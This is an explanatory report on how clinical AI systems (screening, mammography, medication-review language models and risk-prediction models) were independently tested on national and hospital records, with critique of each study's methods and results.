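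False positive rates varied most. Among people with no retinopathy, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates ranged from half a percentage point to 44 points, depending on the comparison. The group with the higher rate also differed between systems, which a hospital could not have predicted from knowing only that both products were certified. Among patients without referable disease, Artelus's system flagged 54.4% of white patients and 37.8% of Black patients, while Eyenuk's flagged 35.8% of white patients and 48.1% of Black patients.

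False positives do patients little harm here, because a person then grades the photographs, as happens now, but they reduce the amount of work the system saves. Among patients with no referable disease, Artelus's system flagged 66.4% of those aged 75 or over and 25.4% of those aged 30 to 44, so a centre with many elderly patients would save much less work.

In the protocol, the researchers planned to use regression models to test whether such differences were larger than chance would produce. In the published paper, they compared the percentages directly, because even trivial differences can be statistically significant in such a large sample. That is reasonable, but it leaves readers to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

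### Sweden's platform for mammograms

A Swedish project, VAI-B (validation of AI in breast imaging), began in 2021 to do something similar for breast screening. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Now local hospitals can determine how AI systems would detect breast cancer* (2023), the platform was ready for trial within about a year. Karolinska led the work, with partners including other universities, two regional health authorities and a company. Some researchers declared potential conflicts of interest, including jobs at medical imaging companies and patents on mammography technology.

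VAI-B combined cloud and local computing, according to an abstract on Lund University's profile of Sophia Zackrisson, one of VAI-B's leaders. Participating hospitals pseudonymised the mammograms and sent them to a private cloud. The AI companies installed their systems there and lost access before the systems processed any images. The images and the AI's scores then went to a Karolinska Institutet server that also held the radiologists' decisions and the diagnoses from Sweden's national breast cancer register.

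The register gave VAI-B a stronger reference standard than the London test had. Researchers in London judged the AI against a human opinion of the same photograph, while those in Sweden could check whether a woman later received a cancer diagnosis, even if she had moved to another part of the country.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested systems from Lunit, Vara and Therapixel on images from the regions of Östergötland, Västmanland and Södermanland. The main dataset had 7,790 examinations of women with cancer and 38,509 of women without. The paper names the three products but reports their results as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3, so a hospital cannot use it to choose between them.

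### How the choice of test data changed the Swedish results

A mammography system scores each examination, and a threshold determines how high a score must be to count as suspicious. Schurz and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it would detect cancer at the same rate as two radiologists reading together. They then examined what would happen if a hospital set the threshold using the wrong data. The table gives the range of changes across the three systems, relative to the rates that a correctly set threshold would give.

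| Threshold set on | Threshold used on | Change in cancer detection rate | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from GE machines | Images from Philips machines | 11% to 33% higher | 63% to 442% higher |
| Images from Philips machines | Images from GE machines | 13% to 33% lower | 39% to 78% lower |
| Women aged 40 to 49 | Women of all screening ages | 19% to 36% higher | 130% to 232% higher |

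A clinic with Philips machines that expected 30 false alarms per 1,000 women would get about 160 in the worst case in the table. An error in the opposite direction is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The clinic would see few false alarms while missing up to a third of the cancers it had expected to find.

The systems also performed differently in Västmanland and Södermanland, although both regions used GE machines. Schurz and colleagues suspect differences in machine models and image-processing software. A single score in a national evaluation could therefore hide failures at particular hospitals, and the records must include each machine's make and software version. Hospitals may need to reset the threshold whenever they replace their equipment.

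The result also depended on how long the researchers waited for a diagnosis. The radiologists had detected 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the examination, 73% of those diagnosed within 24 months, and 54% of those diagnosed within 36 months. A short wait favours radiologists, because many of the cancers diagnosed soon after screening are found only because a radiologist called the woman back. A cancer that the AI flagged and the radiologists missed may take years to appear in the register.

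Schurz and colleagues recommend a follow-up period of 36 months, when the AI systems performed as well as the radiologists. Equal performance does not prove that the comparison is fair, and over three years some women will develop tumours that were not visible in the original images. But the finding shows that an evaluator could make AI look better or worse than radiologists just by changing the follow-up period.

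Sampling the examinations of women without cancer could make national tests cheaper. Of the examinations in 2017, 867 were of women with cancer and about 40,000 were of women without. The researchers kept all 867, took a random sample of 4,334 of the others and weighted the results to restore the true proportions. Using about an eighth of the examinations, they found much the same accuracy for the radiologists as in the full set.

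Karolinska Institutet had expected the platform to reveal bias by age, geographical origin and socioeconomic status. The published analysis covers age, but Schurz and colleagues list ethnic background among the factors they did not investigate.

### What became of VAI-B

Before the research project ended in 2024, its leaders were due to propose how the platform could become a permanent national service. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, gave 18 million kronor to a wider programme that included VAI-B and ran from October 2021 to December 2024. *Incubator for national platforms for systematic validation of AI in diagnostic imaging* (Vinnova, 2025), the project members' closing summary, reports that VAI-B had evaluated systems from four companies using data from five regions. The programme had also built smaller platforms for pathology (VAI-P) and for scans of stroke patients (VAI-S), and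 had studied whether one for prostate cancer was feasible.

The members thought a validation platform could take the legal form of a quality register, as Sweden's national disease registers do. They did not name an organisation to run VAI-B permanently or a source of continuing funding. The images remained in use, and in May 2025 Schurz and colleagues offered to run other researchers' models on them under a collaboration agreement and return summary results. This offer was much more limited than a permanent service that hospitals could have relied on before buying a system.

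### A million examinations in Norway

BreastScreen Norway invites all women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years, so its archive resembles the national collections that a TRE might one day hold. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested version 2.8 of Vara's system on 1,017,208 examinations from this archive, which came from ten breast centres and dated from 2004 to 2021. The researchers worked at Norwegian hospitals, universities and the national cancer registry.

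The system gives each examination two scores, one for picking out women who are almost certainly healthy and another for picking out likely cancers. If radiologists had skipped the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores for suspicion, they would have read about 712,000 fewer examinations and missed 107 (1.8%) of the 5,977 cancers they found at screening. Both radiologists had rated 12 of those 107 as at least moderately suspicious, and Hovda and colleagues thought the AI should probably have scored these higher.

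The 3% of examinations that the AI scored as most suspicious contained 81.5% of the cancers found at screening. They also contained 344 of the 1,812 interval cancers (those diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next invitation). Radiologists had cleared these women, so the AI might have led to earlier treatment for some of them. The researchers did not check whether the AI had marked the place where the tumour later appeared, so some of the 344 may have received high scores by chance.

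The AUROC ranged from 0.896 to 0.937 across centres when interval cancers were included. It was 0.927 for Siemens machines, 0.921 for Hologic, 0.900 for Philips and 0.895 for GE. In Sweden all three systems had done clearly better on Philips images than on GE images, but in Norway the AUROC was almost the same for both. Only one of the ten Norwegian centres used Philips machines, so the Philips result may reflect that centre's patients or staff as much as its equipment.

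Hovda and colleagues compared their figures with an earlier Norwegian test of a different certified system on nearly the same Siemens images. The 10% of examinations rated most suspicious contained 93% of screen-detected cancers with Vara's system and 92% with the other. For interval cancers, the figures were 38% with Vara's system and 45% with the other. Researchers can therefore compare products through repeated tests on one archive, without getting all the companies to take part at once.

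Two features of the study probably make the AI look better than it is. The system could process only examinations with exactly four images, and the researchers left out all others. The London team, by contrast, kept difficult visits in its analysis and counted a technical failure as a flag. The Norwegian researchers also set the 70% and 3% cut-offs on the same examinations they used to measure performance. A clinic has to set its threshold in advance, which exposes it to the errors that Schurz and colleagues measured.

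### The NHS test of COVID-19 models

The NHS had tried independent testing on a national image collection before any of these results appeared. In May 2020 its AI Lab began building the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID), which by February 2022 held over 60,000 images from more than 27 hospital trusts. Companies were then offering hospitals new tools of doubtful reliability for spotting COVID-19 in scans.

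According to NHS England, the Lab tested five models in 2021. One came from a research team, one from a global company and three from start-ups. The Lab's partners included the British Society of Thoracic Imaging, two universities, an NHS trust and Faculty, a company that builds AI systems for clients. For each model, they assembled a test set suited to its intended use, leaving out any images used to train it. They ran the model in a cloud environment that protected the developer's code, measured its performance overall and by age, sex and ethnicity, and reported the results to the developer. They also checked how well the models performed on images from different scanners and on patients who had other illnesses.

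NHS England called the process a valuable blueprint, but its account includes no performance figures. The exercise shows that developers will submit models to an NHS body and that the technical steps are feasible. It does not help a hospital decide whether any of the five models was good enough to use.

### How the tests compare

| | London eye screening | VAI-B | NCCID | BreastScreen Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
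| **Environment** | Purpose-built TRE at one NHS trust | Purpose-built, part cloud and part university server | Cloud environment using a national image database | Not stated |
| **Who ran the test** | Researchers with no commercial interest in the systems | Mainly academics, some with industry ties | NHS team with academics and an AI company | Hospital, university and cancer registry researchers |
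| **Systems** | 8 | 3 in the published results, 4 by the end | 5 | 1, compared with an earlier test of another |
| **Openness** | Results for each named company | Companies named, results coded | Results sent to developers, no figures published | Full results for a named product |
| **Duration** | Three and a half years from first invitations to publication | Funded for just over three years | Carried out in 2021, length not stated | Not stated |

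London offers the best model for openness, since anyone can look up how a named product performed in a given age or ethnic group. But it was slow. Companies keep updating their software, so by the end of a three-year test, hospitals may no longer be able to buy the version tested. For example, the Norwegian and Swedish papers came out within two months of each other in spring 2025, but the Norwegian researchers had tested version 2.8 of Vara's system and the Swedish researchers version 2.1.

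## How did a language model perform on real NHS primary care records?

In 2025, Normand and colleagues tested a language model's medication reviews in the regional trusted research environment (TRE) for Cheshire and Merseyside. The model flagged every patient whom a clinician judged to need a change of treatment, but its full answer was right for fewer than half of the patients.

### What the model received and returned

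The TRE's 2.1 million patient records had a median of 666 GP entries each. The researchers could use coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital episodes, but not free-text consultation notes. The model's input therefore rarely included a doctor's reasons for choosing a drug or what the patient wanted.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, so the team could run it inside the TRE on records that had to stay there. They used Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, to put every patient's history through the same procedure. The model could not consult drug reference books or clinical guidelines. For each patient, it had to state whether anyone needed to act and how probable that was, list the problems with evidence from the record, and propose a remedy.

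### How the researchers chose the patients

The team set aside 200,000 patients and picked 300 of them in three batches of 100:

1. The first batch met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are rules for finding risky prescriptions, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma.
2. The second batch met none of the rules but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP contact.
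3. The third batch also met none of the rules. The model had flagged half of these patients and cleared the other half.

The researchers later found programming errors in two of the ten rules and dropped those two from the analysis of individual rules. They also excluded 23 patients because of problems with their data, which left 277. These patients were deliberately chosen to be more complicated than those on a typical GP's list.

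### Three levels of marking

A clinician with expertise in medication safety marked the model's answers at three levels: whether it had flagged a patient who had an issue, whether it had named the right issues, and whether it had proposed the right remedy. An answer had to be fully right at one level to reach the next.

| Question | Patients it applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model flag a patient who had an issue? | 206 | 206 flagged |
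| Did it name the right issues? | 206 | 121 fully right, 85 partly right |
| Did it propose the right remedy? | 121 | 71 right, 46 partly right, 4 wrong |
| Did it clear a patient who had no issue? | 71 | 59 cleared, 12 flagged |

The model gave the correct remedy for 71 patients, which is 59% of the 121 who reached the third level but only 34% of the 206 with an issue. It also correctly found no issue in 59 patients, so its answers were fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

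Of the 85 partly right lists, 57 mixed real problems with false ones. In the other 28, everything on the list was correct but the model had missed something.

Normand and colleagues used the third batch to estimate how the model would perform among ordinary adults. The model flagged 46% of the larger group from which this batch came. The clinician agreed with 90% of the flags and found no issue in any of the 44 patients the model had cleared. The researchers therefore estimated that 41.5% of adults had an issue that needed action. If the model performed as well in that population as it did on the 277 patients, about 63% of its answers would be fully correct, because most adults would have no issue, and clearing a patient is easier than correctly listing every issue and choosing the right remedy.

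By this estimate, the tool would flag nearly half of all adults, or almost a million people in Cheshire and Merseyside, which would not help a pharmacist much in deciding whom to see first. The eight working safety indicators matched only about 0.14% of patients at any one time. They cover just a few kinds of error, but the gap between the two figures is so wide that the clinician may have been accepting flags that a busy GP would ignore. Finding no missed cases among 44 patients is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 8%, and at that rate sensitivity would be about 91%.

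### Why the records could not supply the right answers

The researchers had first looked for a reference standard in the records, which would have let them score the model on far more patients. NHS staff record the outcome of structured medication reviews as a code. If those codes were reliable, medicines should change more often after reviews that recommended stopping a drug than after reviews that recommended continuing it. Within three months, 30.8% of medicines had changed after reviews that found a problem and 30.2% after reviews that found none. The rates were also similar over other time windows.

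Prescriptions change for many reasons, including new illnesses and supply shortages, and patients can refuse a recommendation. Whether a prescription later changed is therefore a poor guide to whether the review had found a real problem.

The safety indicators were a better guide, but still a poor substitute for a clinician. The clinician agreed with the indicator in 70% of the 73 cases where one had flagged the patient. In 20 of the 22 disagreements, the clinician found a problem that the indicator did not cover.

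A national TRE with coded GP records would have the same difficulty, because the size of a medication review test depends on how many records clinicians have time to read. The London eye-screening test could use 200,000 visits because the screening programme had already graded them.

### Five kinds of failure

The team sorted 178 failures, in 148 patients, into five groups.

In 51 cases the model was overconfident, usually because it recommended a change before anyone had gathered the necessary facts. For example, it recommended immediately stopping verapamil for a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Verapamil slows the heart but can be dangerous in heart failure. The clinician thought she was taking it to control her heart rate. Her doctors needed to confirm this and consider a safer alternative, perhaps with a specialist, before changing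 anything.

Another 49 failures occurred because the model applied standard guidelines to patients they did not suit. For example, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, but the clinician considered stopping them appropriate for someone near the end of life.

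In 30 cases, the model made mistakes about how UK healthcare works. In one, a 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The model treated the smaller tablet as a duplicate and recommended stopping it, but her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model made such mistakes even though its instructions included a warning that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate.

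Factual errors accounted for 25 failures. For example, Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, an angina drug, but in three patients' reviews the model variously described it as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid.

In the remaining 23 cases, the model recommended an unsafe way to reach the right goal. In one case, it identified that a 27-year-old woman's severe obesity made her contraceptive pill less effective. It then recommended stopping the pill before discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception.

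### Were these failures of reasoning?

Normand and colleagues counted every error except the 25 factual ones as a failure to reason about context, a ratio of about 6 to 1. They concluded that giving models more medical knowledge would not solve the main problem. But the ratio depends on how they drew the categories. They attributed the 30 misunderstandings of UK healthcare to a gap in the model's basic knowledge, and if those count as missing knowledge, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

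The instructions probably caused some failures too. They required the model to propose a specific action that would remove the problem, and ruled out answers such as "Refer to specialist" that did not spell out what should happen. In 54 of the 178 failures, the clinician objected that the model had acted before finding out more. One example answer in the instructions, for a patient who also took a beta-blocker, began "Stop verapamil immediately". The most dangerous failure in the study was the model giving the same advice to the woman with heart failure. The researchers acknowledge that asking for decisive answers may have encouraged overconfidence. They had less than a month between fixing the system and losing access to the data, which was too little time to try many other prompts.

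Missing data explain other cases. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin in her GP record, so the model recommended starting it urgently. She must already have been taking insulin, probably supplied by a hospital. A doctor would have realised this, but a complete record would also have prevented the mistake.

### How much harm the advice could have done

A clinician also rated the harm that would result if someone followed the model's advice without checking it. The ratings were no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm, which includes permanent injury, in 7.5%. The verapamil case was the only one rated potentially severe, and none was rated likely to cause death.

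The paper describes these as ratings of individual failures, but the percentages do not fit a total of 178 failures. They fit a total of 147, the number of patients for whom the model's answer was not fully right. If the ratings are per patient, the advice for 12 of the 277 patients (4%) could have caused moderate or severe harm.

The model performed worst for the patients who most need a medication review. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 calculated from the clinician's marks, was 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. It also gave worse answers for older patients and those with more long-term conditions, but age, long-term conditions and number of medicines tend to rise together, and the study could not separate their effects.

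### Different answers to the same record

The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, which produced too many answers for a clinician to mark, so they automated the marking. They used gpt-oss-120b to turn the clinician's comments into lists of correct issues and remedies, and a separate language model then compared each new answer with the lists.

An answer scored 1 if it agreed with the clinician that there was no issue, and 0 if the two disagreed about whether there was one. If both had found issues, the score was the average of two F1 scores, one for issues and one for remedies. An F1 score combines the share of the model's items that are correct (precision) with the share of the correct items that it found (recall):

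F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the model lists four issues and two of them match the clinician's list of three, precision is 50%, recall is 67% and F1 is 0.57.

Scores for the same patient typically varied widely across the ten runs, with an average gap of 0.55 between the best and worst. The model gave highly consistent answers for only 27 of 190 patients.

Even the decision to flag a patient varied between runs. The model repeated its decision in 96.4% of later runs when it had first flagged a patient, but in only 62.9% when it had first cleared one. At that rate, a new run would clear about 37 of the 59 patients the model correctly cleared in the main test. Even if the new run also cleared all 12 patients it had wrongly flagged, specificity would be 69%, well below the published 83%.

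The automated judge's scores varied about a fifth as much as the model's, so the judge did not cause most of the variation. Its scores could still be consistently wrong. Normand and colleagues checked some cases manually but did not report how often the judge's scores matched the manual ones.

### One clinician, who saw the model's answers first

The clinician worked through two screens for each patient. The first showed the record alone and asked only whether it contained enough information for a judgement. The second showed the record beside the model's answer, which the clinician marked without ever having recorded an independent judgement.

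This makes anchoring more likely, which is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reader who has just seen a plausible list of problems may accept doubtful items and overlook missing ones. Anchoring could help to explain why the clinician found no patient with an issue among those the model had not flagged.

To estimate the effect of anchoring, the researchers reasoned that the model should not agree with an unbiased clinician more often than it agrees with itself. From the repeated runs, they calculated an upper limit of 87.8% agreement on whether a patient needed action. The clinician had agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases, and they took the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect.

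That figure is less certain than it seems. If each run of a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, two runs will agree only about 90% of the time, so accuracy can be higher than self-agreement even without anchoring. But this calculation covers only the decision to flag. Anchoring may have affected the marking of issues and remedies more, since those judgements are less clear-cut.

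Because the study used only one clinician, it also could not show how often two experts would disagree. In one case, the clinician marked the model wrong for recommending a statin to a woman with ischaemic heart disease, because her predicted ten-year risk was below the 10% threshold for treatment. That threshold is meant for people who do not yet have cardiovascular disease, so the model may have been right.

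Normand and colleagues chose to have one person mark many cases with detailed comments, rather than have several people mark a few without seeing the answers. They had little choice about the number of reviewers, because only clinicians who already had access to the dataset in the TRE could take part. Outside a TRE, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, used a panel of physicians to review 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where a language model was already in use. But even with one reviewer, Normand and colleagues could have reduced anchoring by asking for a provisional verdict on the first screen.

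### Other models and other ethnic labels

The team used the automated judge to compare six configurations. Three used the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working it does before it answers.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort (the main system) | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 0.426 |
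| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.334 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.239 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 |

The smaller OpenAI model scored 27% lower than the larger one at the same effort. (The paper's figure of 37.4% is how much higher the larger model scored than the smaller one.) MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma with extra medical training, scored higher than ordinary Gemma but far lower than both OpenAI models.

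The comparison favours the main system, because the lists of correct answers came from a clinician who had read that system's output. Another model lost marks if it spotted a real problem that both the main system and the clinician had missed. The differences between the three effort levels are also small enough to be due to chance.

These results do not include the much stronger models released since. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) compared gpt-oss-120b with later models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4, but on sets of test cases rather than records in a TRE.

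In a separate test, the researchers made three copies of each patient's record, identical except for an added line that described the patient as White, Asian or Black. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, so the label made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. This is useful evidence against one kind of bias, but it does not show that the model works equally well for real patients in each group, whose illnesses, medicines and gaps in their records may differ.

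### The team's stake in the result

The lead researchers, who had configured the system themselves, worked for the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a unit of the UK government. According to Mark Say's *i.AI develops MedGuard tool for pharmacists*, the unit had built a tool called MedGuard to find patients at risk from their prescriptions and hoped to test it in clinical trials. The study's published code also uses the MedGuard name. The tool Say describes could consult the British National Formulary, the standard UK guide to medicines, but the system in the study could not, so the two may also differ in other ways.

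Despite this stake, the researchers published 45 descriptions of failures, the full instructions to the model and their code. Outsiders can use these to question individual judgements, as in the statin case, without seeing the records.

### Language models in other secure environments

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026), Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust gave GPT-4 free-text notes, which the Cheshire and Merseyside study lacked. They used the model to draft the summaries that hospitals send to GPs when patients go home. They worked in the trust's own secure data environment, which covers five hospitals, and reached GPT-4 through a private connection to Microsoft's cloud.

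Doctors picked 52 hospital stays of patients they had treated. The team used 43 to develop the system and held back nine for the final test. The doctors were willing to sign eight of the nine summaries, five of them only after minor changes. With so few cases, the true share of acceptable summaries could be anywhere from 57% to 98%. Only one doctor marked each summary, and the doctors who did the marking had helped write the instructions.

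The secure environment created some of the difficulties. Staff had removed dates from the notes to protect patients, which made it harder for the model to put events in order. The cloud service's standard filter also blocked some prompts because it classified their language as violent, so the team had to change the filter's settings. Even with the free text, the doctors said they would have needed to ask the treating team for more information in three of the nine test cases.

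Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a much larger test of GPT-4o-mini, on 1,294 hospital stays, but does not name the computing environment. Half of the stays had an AI summary and half had the clinician's original. Twelve doctors assessed the summaries without knowing which were which. With only minor changes, they approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians', a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Some AI summaries contained incorrect information.

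*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models in a secure offline environment. The records came from 183 patients in one Finnish hospital region and included long passages of free text. An oncologist had answered up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as which breast had the tumour and whether the cancer had spread. The models answered the same questions, 1,664 in all.

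The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for a simple program that searched for matching words. The oncologist reviewed the answers marked wrong and found clinically significant errors in 48, or 2.9% of all answers. In 16 cases, the model answered one wording of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on the other.

These scores are much higher than those in Cheshire and Merseyside, largely because the task was easier. The models had to find facts in a record and choose from listed answers, while a medication review requires a decision about what to do. The Finnish test also left out many of the harder questions. The oncologist answered every question twice, two months apart, and Saukkoriipi and colleagues removed the 12.6% on which the two answers differed.

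The Finnish team also compressed the models to reduce their memory use. Llama-3.1-70B still got 92.1% right at one level of compression, but its accuracy fell to 65.1% at another level that saved less memory. An evaluator who compresses a model to fit a TRE's computers may therefore be testing a much worse system than the one a hospital would use.

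## Do risk-prediction models hold up on another country's records?

Risk-prediction models are easier to evaluate than the medication reviews in Cheshire and Merseyside, because later records show who fell ill. Researchers have run several finished models from one country on another's records. Most ranked patients by risk almost as well as they had in the original country, although a Danish model for pancreatic cancer did much worse in the United States. The predicted probabilities are less reliable and may need correcting even when the ranking is accurate.

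### How researchers tested Delphi-2M in Denmark

Delphi-2M estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases from age, sex, past diagnoses, body mass index (BMI), smoking and drinking. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 1.93 million people in Denmark's national registers. (The team behind Foresight, a similar model trained on national records for England, never released its results.)

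The model adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to process diagnoses in place of words. It gives each disease a daily rate, which converts into a probability:

Probability within a year = 1 − exp(−daily rate × 365.25)

A disease rate of 0.0001 a day means a 3.6% chance of getting the disease within a year. In UK Biobank, Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as standard risk scores, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test.

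The model was transferred to Denmark without any of the British data, according to the University of Copenhagen (2025). The Danish analysis followed the security rules of Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. The team that built the model also ran the test, so the test was not independent.

The researchers first had to make the Danish records look like the British ones. UK Biobank stores diagnoses as codes from the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), in which E11 means type 2 diabetes. Danish hospitals used the eighth edition until the mid-1990s, so the team converted the older codes with a published mapping. They kept only the first record of each disease and dropped codes that UK Biobank lacked. The Danish registers had no information on BMI, smoking or drinking, so the model ran without them.

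The team took everyone in Denmark who was aged 50 to 80 on 1 January 2016 and gave the model only the diagnoses made by then. They ignored the following year and counted new diagnoses from 1 January 2017 to 1 January 2018. Without the gap, a diagnosis that doctors were already investigating could have counted as a successful prediction.

The researchers kept the model's parameters fixed. Adjusting them to the Danish records would have meant testing a model partly fitted to those records. They then calculated the AUROC for each of 796 diagnosis codes with at least 25 cases.

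The average AUROC was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in a test with the same design on 471,057 UK Biobank participants. The diseases the model predicted well in Britain were mostly the ones it predicted well in Denmark. Shmatko and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.76 for UK Biobank, but that test had no gap year, so comparing it with the Danish result would exaggerate the drop in performance. Even 0.69 may slightly overstate the model's performance, because most of those participants' earlier records were in its training data.

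### What could explain the Danish result

Shmatko and colleagues concluded that many of the patterns the model had learned reflect how illnesses really develop, and that differences between the two collections explain the small drop in performance. They did not work out how much each difference contributed. The missing lifestyle data probably lowered performance, and the conversion of old codes may have too. The sources of the diagnoses also differed, as the Danish ones came from hospitals, while UK Biobank's came from hospitals, GPs and participants.

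That last difference matters because Delphi-2M had picked up patterns created by how UK Biobank collected its data. Some participants had no linked records from a particular source, so whole groups of diagnoses were missing for them. The model predicted diseases found only in hospital records about ten times as often for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Part of this is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part comes from the gaps in the data. In Denmark, nearly every recorded diagnosis comes from a hospital, so having an earlier hospital diagnosis is much less informative.

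Everyone in UK Biobank had to be alive at recruitment, so its records contain no deaths before then. This distorts estimates of mortality and of diseases that kill quickly.

Faults like these could make the predicted probabilities wrong while barely changing the ranking. Predicted rates closely matched observed rates in UK Biobank, but the paper's main text gives no calibration results for Denmark.

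### From Danish hospitals to American veterans

An earlier model had performed much worse when applied to another country's records. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained a model on the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million people in Denmark's national patient register, of whom 23,985 had pancreatic cancer. They then applied it to the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national records, changing only the diagnosis codes, which they converted to the Danish format. They also trained a model of the same type from scratch on the veterans' records.

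The table shows how well each model predicted cancer within three years. The second row compares the cancer rate among the 0.1% of patients the model ranked as highest risk with the rate among all patients.

| | Danish model in Denmark | Danish model on US veterans | New model on US veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.710 | 0.775 |
| Cancer rate in the top 0.1%, relative to average | 105 times | 57 times | 80 times |

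Retraining on the American records recovered about two-fifths of the lost AUROC. That part of the loss came from patterns in the Danish model that did not suit those records. The rest remained, possibly because the cancer is harder to predict from the American records. The new model also had only about a seventh as many cancer cases available, which may have limited its performance.

The two sets of records were very different. Half the Danish patients were women, compared with 14% of the veterans. The median Danish patient had 22 diagnosis codes over 23 years, and the median veteran had 188 over 12 years. Placido and colleagues suspected that doctors in the two systems record codes at different rates, that people seek care at different points, and that billing rules affect what American doctors write down. Veterans also move in and out of the department's care, which leaves gaps in their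 records.

Care pathways also affected the predictions. Some of the most useful clues, such as jaundice, appeared in the last months before the cancer diagnosis. When the team trained the model without diagnoses from the 12 months before the cancer diagnosis, its AUROC in Denmark fell to 0.827. The number of such clues in a record depends partly on how quickly doctors investigate symptoms.

The researchers also had to change how they defined a case. In Denmark they relied on diagnosis codes, and 88% of those cases also appeared in the national cancer registry. Among veterans with a code for pancreatic cancer, only 32% appeared in the department's cancer registry. Some of the others had codes that were entered in error or during visits to rule the disease out, and some had been treated elsewhere. The team therefore counted as cases only veterans who had a code and also appeared in the registry.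 If they had used codes alone, they would have marked the model wrong for giving a low risk to people who never had the cancer.

Placido and colleagues concluded that very different health systems need their own models, although a small system might benefit from an imported one that passes a local test. The American work has since moved towards local models. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, trained a new model on veterans' records with 19,426 cases and found that adding prescriptions to the diagnoses improved its predictions.

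### Swapping models between Sweden and Denmark

When a model scores worse abroad, the cause may be the model or the new patients. Building a model in each country and testing both models in both countries helps to separate these causes. Nielsen, Dobrosavljevic and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development and external validation of machine learning approaches for risk prediction*, with models that predicted cardiovascular disease within five years. They used national registers covering 48,818 people with schizophrenia in Sweden and 31,225 in Denmark.

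| AUROC | Swedish patients | Danish patients |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish model | 0.745 | 0.720 |
| Danish model | 0.746 | 0.722 |

The Swedish model's lower score in Denmark must be due to differences in the patients or their records rather than the model, because the model built in Denmark did no better there.

The two countries were unusually well suited to exchanging models. Both have national registers of hospital diagnoses and prescriptions, and about 9% to 10% of patients in each developed cardiovascular disease. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that either country could use the other's model without losing performance. The AUROCs support this conclusion for ranking patients by risk, but they do not establish that the predicted probabilities are accurate in the other country.

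### A model that ranks correctly but overstates risk

In a hypothetical example, a hospital imports a model and tests it on 3,000 patients. The model sorts them into three groups of 1,000.

| Predicted risk | Cases predicted | Cases observed | Risk after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 26 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 200 | 111 | 11.1% |
| 40% | 400 | 250 | 25.0% |

The model ranks the groups correctly, because groups with higher predictions had more cases. But it predicted 650 cases and only 387 occurred. If the hospital offers preventive treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it will treat the middle group, whose actual risk is 11%.

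Recalibration corrects the probabilities without rebuilding the model. It usually adjusts the odds, the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A risk of 20% has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. In this example, halving everyone's odds makes the predictions match the results. The middle group's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, which is a risk of 0.125 ÷ 1.125 = 11.1%.

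The general formula is:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The simplest method leaves b at 1 and chooses a so that the total number of predicted cases matches the number observed. Here a is ln(0.5), or −0.69. A fuller method also estimates b, the calibration slope, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. The slope would be below 1 for a model that *Perioperative risk scores* gives as an example, which predicts a risk of nearly 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and nearly 0% for patients whose real risk is 25%.

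Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so the AUROC does not change. *Clinical prediction models for patients undergoing total hip arthroplasty* tested four models on the Dutch national register of joint replacements and found that recalibration made the probabilities more accurate but did not improve discrimination.

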